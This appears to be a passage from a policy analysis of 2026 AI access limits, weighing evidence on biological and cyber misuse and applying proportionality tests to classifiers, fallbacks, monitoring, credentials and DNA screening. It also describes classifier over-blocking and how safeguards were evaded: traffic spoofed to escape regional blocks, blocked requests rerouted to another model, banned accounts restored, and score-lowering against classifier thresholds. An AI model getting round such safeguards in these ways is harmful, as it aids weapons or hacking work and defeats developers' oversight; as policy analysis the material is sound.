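In early 2024 researchers had hardly measured any of these quantities. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models, whose weights anyone can download, by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and existing technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to say how large this risk was, and expected the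 risk to change as models and defences improved. Their conclusion applies to models of the Llama 2 era and is not a finding about the models of 2026.

Researchers have since run experiments with control groups and compared models on much harder tasks. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what people can already get elsewhere.

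### Biology: a trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to carry out the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

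All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in biology. They got a goal, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a kind used in gene therapy.

The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded at it about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times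 as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish all three tasks, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results therefore make a very large effect unlikely but are consistent with a moderate one. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

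The trial suggests that limiting access to mid-2025 models to stop novices would have a small benefit at best. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. But the trial did not test later models or include trained scientists, who can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. It also provides no evidence about a state programme with its own laboratories.

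### Biology: what experts gain

Newer evidence comes mainly from developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold as a precaution, but judges that it has not reached the second.

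Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median score in biology was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0.

In another exercise, five teams, each combining biologists with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. If AI can make up for missing expertise in this way, a limit could deny valuable help to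 an attacker, but it would also deny that help to people trying to protect crops.

The model also made serious mistakes, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses it had guessed. Users who knew enough to challenge its answers caught more of these errors, while others kept working with them. So trained scientists may well gain the most, and their dangerous requests are the hardest for a classifier to distinguish from legitimate work.

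Mowshowitz quotes results for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reviewers found the model good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

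None of these exercises had a control group that worked without AI, so graders and participants had to estimate how much the AI helped. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, notes that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also raises the concern that Anthropic had not asked an outside organisation to check its conclusions.

Judging each model against the one before it can also understate the danger, because five releases in a row could each add little to the last but together add a great deal to what a textbook offers. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached the second threshold, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Marginal risk should be measured against whatever people could still use if the limit held, which does not include the developer's other restricted models.

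### Hacking: writing exploits and finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. Critics suspected that the company was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

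Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. According to the security startup AISLE, even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as discoveries. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. More generally, the model seemed to raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves defenders time.

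In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that its independent tests found a marked improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

On this evidence, a block on writing exploits, like the one on Fable 5.1, could reduce the danger more than a block on searching for flaws, because older and smaller models can already find flaws fairly well. Epoch AI expects that if many people had access to the abilities of Mythos, defenders would have to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

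Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not what a particular person would achieve with it. The best evidence of what people achieve is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on real misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Several criminals, and an activist with stolen access keys, sustained attacks on many victims, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled operators. So both states and people with few resources have benefited from AI in hacking. None of these attackers used a Fable or Mythos model in their hacking, and Anthropic could not observe how well they would have done with another company's model.

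### Whom the limits stopped

In the same report, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes suspected biological misuse. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served a weapons programme. Anthropic also details five cases from its wider investigations. All involved working scientists, and the company does not assert that they meant harm.

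Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before its release, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published facts do not establish that. In one case, researchers planned to work at a military institute to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. That is alarming, but a government might fund similar research to prepare a vaccine.

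Anthropic does not offer its models in the regions where these scientists worked, but all five projects had already got around that regional restriction. In the chikungunya case, a platform serving dozens of life scientists made its traffic appear to come from the United States. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request for help with a grant application, so the platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to answer such requests. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

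The classifier was more effective against a researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals. It blocked the subject on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. This is probably the best evidence in the report that a limit reduced the danger.

The other three projects met little resistance. A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic says it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop such work. It banned those researchers for evading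 the regional block, which gave it a reason to act when the purpose of the research was unclear.

These cases suggest that limits work worst against people with colleagues, money and a reason to hide. In a blocked country, a scientist who obeys the rules loses access completely, while one who pays a reseller keeps it. But the report covers only users whom Anthropic detected. It would miss anyone who gave up after the first refusal or evaded every check, so it can't show what share of dangerous users the limits stopped. It also contains no biological case involving a lone novice, the kind of user the classifier was built to stop.

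A limit only has to reduce the danger somewhat to be suitable. The classifier meets this test for the dangerous viruses it covers, because a researcher forced to use a much weaker model gets less help. The case for the regional block is weaker because every scientist in these examples had evaded it, though it probably makes access harder and discourages less determined people.

### Limits that do nothing, or backfire

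A limit can also make people less safe if it weakens defenders more than attackers. Suppose criminals attempt 100 break-ins a year and 20 succeed, because defenders use AI to fix flaws quickly. Limiting everyone's access to the AI reduces the attempts to 80. But defenders now take longer to fix their software, so 30% of the attempts succeed and successful break-ins rise to 24. Although the limit prevented some attempts, it fails the suitability test because it increased the harm it was meant to reduce.

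A limit is most likely to hinder defenders more than attackers when attackers can use stolen accounts or other models while defenders follow the rules. A developer can avoid this by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Giving everyone access at once would be riskier in biology than in software. A programmer can often fix a flaw within days, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so attackers could benefit well before defenders do.

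A limit is useless if an equally capable model is freely available. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. But the free model has to be as good at the dangerous task, and a small model that recognises a known software flaw may not be able to find a new one. Even if an equally good free model arrives six months later, the limit gives defenders those six months to fix their software.

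Developers can shorten that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used them to improve its own models. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

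The argument from availability becomes less convincing if every developer uses it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Each can correctly say that its own limit achieves nothing because people can use the other model. But if both drop their limits for that reason, they create a danger they could have prevented together. A court reviewing a law that binds both companies should therefore compare the danger when both restrict their models with the danger when neither does. A company that acts alone can't count on its rival to restrict its model too, so it would have to show that its limit delays attackers or makes their work harder even while the other model remains available.

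## Looking for a narrower safeguard that protects as well

A limit that reduces the danger can still be wider than it has to be. The necessity step compares it with other measures that someone could take instead. Let H be the expected harm that remains with a measure in place, and B the burden that the measure puts on legitimate users. A limit L fails this step if there is an available measure A for which

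B(A) < B(L) and H(A) ≤ H(L)

H includes the harm done by people who evade the measure, so if many attackers get around a wide limit, a narrower safeguard may match its protection more easily than it seems.

Few limits fail a test that requires the narrower alternative to protect just as well, because a narrower measure usually lets a little more danger through. The total block on chemistry passed because the alternative, a filter that missed one dangerous question in ten, would have allowed more harm. Legal scholars disagree about whether that is the right result.

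### When the alternative protects slightly less

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court words the second condition strictly. A law is unnecessary if the legislature could have chosen an "equally effective" means that restricted the right less. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy derives this rule from the idea that rights are principles, which the state must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. If another measure would serve the public aim just as well and restrict the right less, the state has limited the right more than the aim requires.

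Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, argues that the strict rule is sometimes too hard on governments and sometimes too easy on them. It can be too hard because somebody can nearly always think of a gentler measure. For example, Germany required tobacco companies to print health warnings on cigarette packets. Making the companies contribute to an education campaign might work better without changing their packets, so a strict judge could strike down a warning that few people find unreasonable. To avoid such results, judges often keep the strict wording but defer to the government's view that nothing gentler would work, which leaves the right with little protection.

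The rule can be too easy for a restriction to pass, because hardly any alternative is exactly as effective. Germany once banned the sale of sweets that looked like chocolate but were mostly puffed rice. The Constitutional Court found the ban unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well. But some people don't read labels, so the ban must have prevented more mistakes. Bilchitz concludes that the court relaxed its own rule to reach a sensible result.

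Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends the strict reading. Barak (2012) argues in *Necessity* that, of all the means that may advance the law's purpose, the legislator must choose the one that least limits the right. An alternative that works less well, or costs the state more, does not make the law fail at this step. Barak would have the judge consider it during balancing.

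Israel's Supreme Court took this approach in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the separation barrier in the West Bank. Palestinian villagers proposed other routes that would have harmed them less. The court accepted the army's view that those routes would give Israelis less security, so the army's route passed the necessity step. But it failed the balancing step because the harm to the villagers was disproportionate. According to *The Benefits and Dangers of Proportionality Review*, Israeli judges use this last step to look for a measure that achieves slightly less of the goal but does much less damage.

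Bilchitz would have decided the case at necessity. Under his moderate reading, a judge first identifies the feasible alternatives and keeps those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", the phrase Canadian judges use. The judge then estimates roughly how much each one restricts the right, and decides which is best overall. If harm and burden had a common unit, an alternative that passed the threshold would defeat the limit when

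B(L) − B(A) > H(A) − H(L)

In words, the relief for legitimate users must be worth more than the lost protection. The chemistry filter meets this condition with the invented figures used earlier.

Bilchitz's approach puts some balancing into the necessity step. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, has criticised Canadian judges for doing the same, because value judgments can then pass for findings of fact. Bilchitz replies that nobody can compare measures without such judgments. He still keeps a separate task for the last step. If shooting a thief were the only way to protect some property, a law allowing police to do so would pass the necessity test, but a court would still have to decide at the last step whether protecting the property justified taking a life.

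The choice between Barak and Bilchitz matters a great deal if the judge reaches balancing and weighs the block alone, because the block then survives, but it makes no difference if the judge compares the block with the filter at some point. *Necessity or balancing* describes an experiment that found strong evidence that looking for less restrictive means protects rights more than balancing does. That favours Bilchitz's reading for AI limits, where two versions of a filter will almost never be equally safe. However, his threshold is hard to apply to rare disasters, because people will disagree about whether a safeguard that stops nine in ten mass poisonings protects the public in a real and substantial manner.

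The available alternatives also depend on how the developer describes its aim. Only a total block can stop a model from ever answering a dangerous chemistry question, but if the aim is to prevent mass poisonings, stricter controls on the sale of ingredients become an alternative. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan recommend that policy analysts compare several distinct options, which serves the necessity test better than comparing different settings of the same filter.

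### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to find distinct options by dividing the path from a plan to its consequences into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. A person first needs the capabilities to carry out the misuse, the misuse then causes harm by some route, and society can respond afterwards.

Access limits are one of several measures that work at the capability stage. A developer can also train a model to be bad at the dangerous task or check who its users are. A government can restrict the chips that run the model, or the physical materials that an attacker needs. Later, a social media platform can slow the spread of AI-written propaganda or label it. Governments can respond by prosecuting the person responsible and giving companies a reason to prevent the next case. US law, for example, lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which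 encourages banks to invest in security.

For toxins like those that MegaSyn designed, Anderljung and Hazell find safeguards at the later stages weak. An attacker could strike in too many places for anyone to protect them all, and punishment after a poisoning comes too late for the victims. They therefore support limits on the model, including the toxicity filter, approval process and log described earlier. People could still train their own model, but fewer would manage it. Anderljung and Hazell still consider measures outside AI probably more important. Companies that make chemicals to order could screen customers' requests and cooperate with the police, and governments could control the equipment and materials for producing poisons.

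In most other cases, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene late. A model's developer sees a request long before anyone is harmed and often has to guess what the user will do with the answer. Someone who intervenes later knows what the user produced and how they used it, and can therefore restrict fewer legitimate users.

A fraudulent email written to trick one person into revealing a password can look much like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write such emails would also refuse many harmless ones. Filters on incoming mail provide much of the protection with far less disruption. Researchers at Microsoft and Google once estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it.

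Anderljung and Hazell consider capability limits more justified under three conditions, which need not all hold at once:

- Measures at later stages don't work well enough. Defending a city against a nuclear weapon is so difficult that governments try to stop others from acquiring one.
- The misuse would do very great harm, or more harm than the legitimate uses do good. They put DeepNude, an app that removed women's clothes in photographs, in the second group.
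- The limit hardly affects legitimate users. An invisible mark in AI-generated images, for example, lets platforms identify them without stopping anyone from making them.

Biological weapons clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether a limit on biology questions meets the third depends on how the developer designs it.

### Classifiers and fallbacks

A classifier can check each request and block those whose wording shows they are dangerous. It mostly burdens specialists, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

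A classifier's main weakness is that it can judge a request only by its text. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Users can describe their purpose, but they can also lie. A dangerous project may also consist largely of questions that look ordinary individually. Developers also keep classifiers small to avoid delays for users, and a small classifier can miss something that the larger model understands.

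A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Wybitul notes that this is hard to do without side effects and that many methods only hide the knowledge. Removal is also a broader limit, because it denies the knowledge even to researchers with a good reason to use it. *Structured access* (2022) proposed an early alternative, in which a developer who did not want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical texts in the training data and turn away anyone who planned to use the model for diagnosis.

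Whether to refuse a blocked request outright or pass it to a weaker model is one of the few questions the strict necessity test can settle. If everyone can already use the weaker model, passing the request to it adds no danger, because the user could have asked that model directly. The user is also better off, so an outright refusal fails the test. This holds only if the weaker model's own safeguards still apply.

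Falling back to a weaker model protects people only to the extent that the weaker model is unhelpful to an attacker. The fallback worked fairly well against the bird flu researcher, but as weaker models improve, a developer will have to check again how much they would help an attacker.

### Monitoring behaviour over time

A developer that examines many requests together can recognise a project that no single request reveals. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who repeatedly produce suspicious content, then investigating them or reducing their access. A chemistry teacher who asks one alarming question would not be flagged, and the developer would not have to refuse answers to everyone because of what a few might do.

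But the developer has to keep and examine records of requests from its customers, who include lawyers, journalists and companies with trade secrets. Some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may restrict its most permissive models under such arrangements because it cannot see how people use them. Wybitul recommends privacy-preserving tools such as Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use Claude. These tools reduce the intrusion, but a developer must still identify a dangerous customer to suspend them.

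Monitoring fails if a single answer is enough to cause the harm, because the user already has the answer by the time it is detected. It also works less well against people who can replace a suspended account, as the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case did within days.

Anderljung and Hazell point out that developers have reason to hide their detection methods, just as speed cameras work less well if drivers know where they are. But under human rights law, people should be able to find and understand the rules that restrict them. A developer can partly meet both demands by publishing what it forbids but not how it detects violations.

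### Access by credential

Wybitul's proposal combines a classifier with checks on the user. Experts would divide a subject into categories by risk, and the developer would decide what proof each category requires. In an example from biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When a model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the classifier is confident and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and states what proof is required. In a borderline case, it might generate the answer but record the exchange and review it before delivery.

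The experts would have to split broad topics into parts, such as how to obtain, grow and purify a dangerous microbe and how to operate the equipment. Governments have already done something similar for chemicals in the lists attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which cover both weapons and the substances used to make them. Some dangerous knowledge may be harder to divide this way, because legitimate work needs every part of it.

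Existing identity-check services charge less than $2 per user. These checks deter some people and help investigators afterwards, but they don't establish what a user intends. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle pathogens safely, but it gives little indication of why they want to. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases might well have qualified.

Wybitul separates two uses of credentials, which fare differently under the necessity test. In one, a developer demands a credential for answers it would otherwise refuse. This leaves no user worse off and gives some users access they did not have. Wybitul argues that it need not reduce safety if the check is strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. But a few would still get through, so this alternative, too, protects slightly less than the limit it replaces.

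The developer can also require credentials for answers that are now freely available. This would make it harder to assemble a weapon from answers that look harmless individually, but it adds a burden. To estimate that burden, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires a check for every question about pathogens. Using Anthropic's usage data, he calculates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he notes that one existing classifier mistakenly refuses harmless queries at a rate of about 0.5%.

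An average over all queries can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If 1,000 users each asked 100 questions, a rate of 0.85% would mean 850 interrupted questions. If those all came from ten virologists, the system would interrupt 85 of each virologist's 100 questions. An honest virologist with a certificate might need to pass the check only once, but one without a certificate would lose most of the model's value.

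Nobody has tested the whole system, and Wybitul's boldest idea remains theoretical. It would confine each dangerous subject to a separate part of the model, so that anyone who kept that part from activating would also lose the knowledge stored in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement that checks permission only when a user requests a dual-use capability, so most people would never have to identify themselves. Users who have passed a review get the full model, and others get a version without that capability.

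### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI has applied this approach to hacking since February 2026. The company acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and selected organisations could apply for more permissive models.

By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It said it wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity verification, to decide who gets access. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

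In August, OpenAI introduced two Daybreak tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Daybreak Red also allows users to simulate attacks (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Anthropic and Google run similar schemes for vetted defenders.

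Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in an internal OpenAI evaluation, the model for vetted users completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard model completed 1.5%. An honest specialist without approval can therefore get almost no help with this kind of work from the standard model.

The same gap would make a stolen account useful to an attacker. OpenAI's researchers used its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. As of November 2026, only some approved Red customers had the model, though OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. OpenAI had already decided in May to require individual users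 of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. Such measures reduce account theft but don't help if an approved user turns malicious.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) objects that vetting favours companies that can afford compliance contracts. The volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't afford them, although the same companies depend on their code. When equally capable models become widely available, those volunteers will face attackers without the head start the companies had.

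OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. It reported in April that it had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, which helps some maintainers who lack access to the most permissive models. In September, with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. It is also testing its general model Astra for defensive work with more individual researchers. O'Shei's criticism still applies to anyone who maintains important software but belongs to none of these groups.

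### Screening orders for DNA

Some DNA synthesis companies compare orders with sequences from known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening can stop someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from any source, including a textbook or a free AI model. It puts no burden on a student who only wants to understand a virus, but researchers who order unusual sequences face delays and questions.

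Screening DNA orders cannot stop an attacker who doesn't need manufactured DNA, and it works poorly if some suppliers don't do it. Comparing orders with known pathogens is also less reliable when a new design resembles none of them. AI that helped people invent such designs would therefore weaken the safeguard.

A developer cannot make DNA companies screen their orders, so this alternative is mainly available to governments. A government that restricted a model's biology answers without first requiring screening would need to explain why. A developer can reasonably take existing screening as given and ask how much danger its model adds.

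Several narrow measures may together protect as well as one wide limit. Suppose a total block on biology questions would stop 95 of 100 attempts to make a biological weapon. A narrow classifier stops 70, monitoring catches 15 of the remaining 30, and DNA suppliers stop 10 of the last 15 by refusing orders. Five attempts get through, the same number as with the total block, and students can still ask about cell division. In practice the combination would probably do worse, because an attacker skilled enough to evade one safeguard is more likely to evade the next.

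A government has to decide how much protection it is seeking before anyone can say whether narrower measures provide it. Otherwise, it could reply that it wants both the block and the screening, which would leave fewer than two attempts. It could say the same about any alternative, and then no limit would ever fail the necessity test.

### "Less restrictive" is not one scale

The formal test treats the burden B as a single number. The safeguards, however, burden people in different ways.

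| Safeguard | Answers lost | Privacy lost | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level classifier | Harmless ones near the boundary | Little, if the developer keeps no records | Specialists in the restricted subject |
| Fallback | None, but some are worse | Same as for the classifier | People whose task needs the stronger model |
| Monitoring over time | None until the developer acts against the user | A lot, and for every user | People with confidential work |
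| Credentials | None for approved users, all restricted ones for others | The developer can link requests to a real person | Students, amateurs and researchers whose country issues no accepted certificate |
| DNA order screening | None | The supplier checks who the customer is | Researchers who need unusual sequences |

Replacing a total block on virology with a requirement to hold a biosafety certificate helps a virologist at a large university, but not an equally competent one in a country that doesn't issue such certificates. Wybitul suggests that developers review virologists in those countries individually until they can agree with local authorities on equivalent documents.

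Identity checks can be worse than a block for some people. If a developer required identification for all questions about nerve agents, a dissident investigating a government's chemical weapons might prefer to ask nothing. Judges could disagree about which measure restricts people more. The US Supreme Court treated age checks on pornographic websites as an incidental burden on adults, whereas EU judges examine large-scale collection of personal data very strictly.

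A developer can avoid this dispute by keeping the block and letting people lift it by identifying themselves, since those who value their privacy can stay where they were. Requiring identification from everyone in return for a narrower block leaves some people better off and others worse off, and no neutral measurement can rank that arrangement against the original block. Bilchitz argues that judges must then work out what the right is meant to protect. If it protects the freedom to inquire without the authorities watching, checking every user's identity may restrict that freedom more than wrongly refusing a few answers.

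### Whether a safeguard three months away is available

A better classifier may be a few months of work away, so it matters whether a safeguard that doesn't exist yet counts as a possible alternative. Bilchitz shows that almost no limit would survive if anything physically achievable counted, while almost every limit would survive if a lack of money or staff always excused the government. Bilchitz prefers to count what is feasible in practice, provided the judge checks the government's claims.

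In *S v Williams* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that sentencing young offenders to whipping was unconstitutional. The state had argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The judges examined alternatives such as community service and supervision. They recognised that some of these might not be available in practice, but said the state should provide the resources needed to uphold the constitution.

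If an AI developer's only reliable classifier blocks every biology question, and a precise one will take three months to build, the wide block can be necessary for now. A permanent block is not necessary, because a three-month block followed by the precise classifier would protect as well and restrict people less. Since software projects often run late, a fixed date for reviewing the block makes more sense than one on which it ends automatically. Until the precise classifier is ready, the developer should still choose the mildest block it can, for instance by using a fallback instead of refusing.

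OpenAI placed a temporary limit of this kind on its Astra model. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI later released it to the public.

A promised safeguard should count only if there is good reason to expect it to work. Identity checks already exist, so a developer can hardly call them unavailable. Wybitul's separate parts for dangerous subjects may never work, so nobody should have to lift a limit because of them. The hardest case is a developer that could have built a precise classifier a year ago and did not. Removing the block at once could endanger people who had no part in the delay. But by the reasoning in *Williams*, failing to spend money on the problem is a poor excuse for keeping the block, and the developer should have to show that it has begun work on the replacement.

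## How Anthropic's limits narrowed during 2026

Anthropic loosened the limits on its strongest models in June, August and September 2026. It is fair to ask of each change whether the company could have used the narrower limit earlier.

### From selected organisations to the public

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said it could not share the model with the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. The warning caused panic among executives and government officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). About 150 organisations initially received the model through Project Glasswing (TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026)). Access later expanded to several hundred organisations worldwide, mostly concerned with infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's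 *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

Everyone else, including people who would never have asked about hacking, was unable to use the model at all. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such capabilities to all users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. The April restriction was therefore necessary only while no such safeguards were available.

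On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with new classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported that they found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it had done so earlier, it might have been able to end the April restriction sooner. But the delay gave Glasswing members time to fix their software, so an earlier release would have meant less protection.

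The public release gave most users a stronger model but also more monitoring and somewhat less privacy, because Anthropic's 30-day data retention covered Fable 5 too, even for business customers. The company promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it.

### The biology block and its safety margin

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In June the company said it no longer relied on them because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, could significantly help such attackers if it had no safeguards at all. It still believed that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon, but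 said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The new classifiers therefore covered most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

The block was so broad partly because Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. A wide margin catches disguised requests and makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the truly dangerous ones start at 70. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 upwards, an attacker who can lower the score by 10 points can get through a request that deserves 75. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same trick unlocks only requests that deserve 40 to 49, which are harmless. The attacker would have to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a dangerous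 request through. However, the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Fable 5's excessive blocking became a running joke, and some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow. The new version described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on it. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

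Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health professionals could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, but by then it was Opus 5, which was newer and better than the substitute users got in June. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September.

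In June the classifier mostly had to recognise that a request was about biology. In August, after the rewriting, it had to distinguish a patient's question about an infection from a researcher's question about changing the virus that causes it.

### September: new rules for hacking

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presented Fable 5.1 partly as an answer to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's promise of "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. An intervention is any time a safeguard refuses, redirects or stops the work.

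Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, a use that Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which commercial software is usually distributed. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often don't, so Anthropic regards work on binaries as more typical of an attack. The company admits that this restriction also hinders some harmless researchers.

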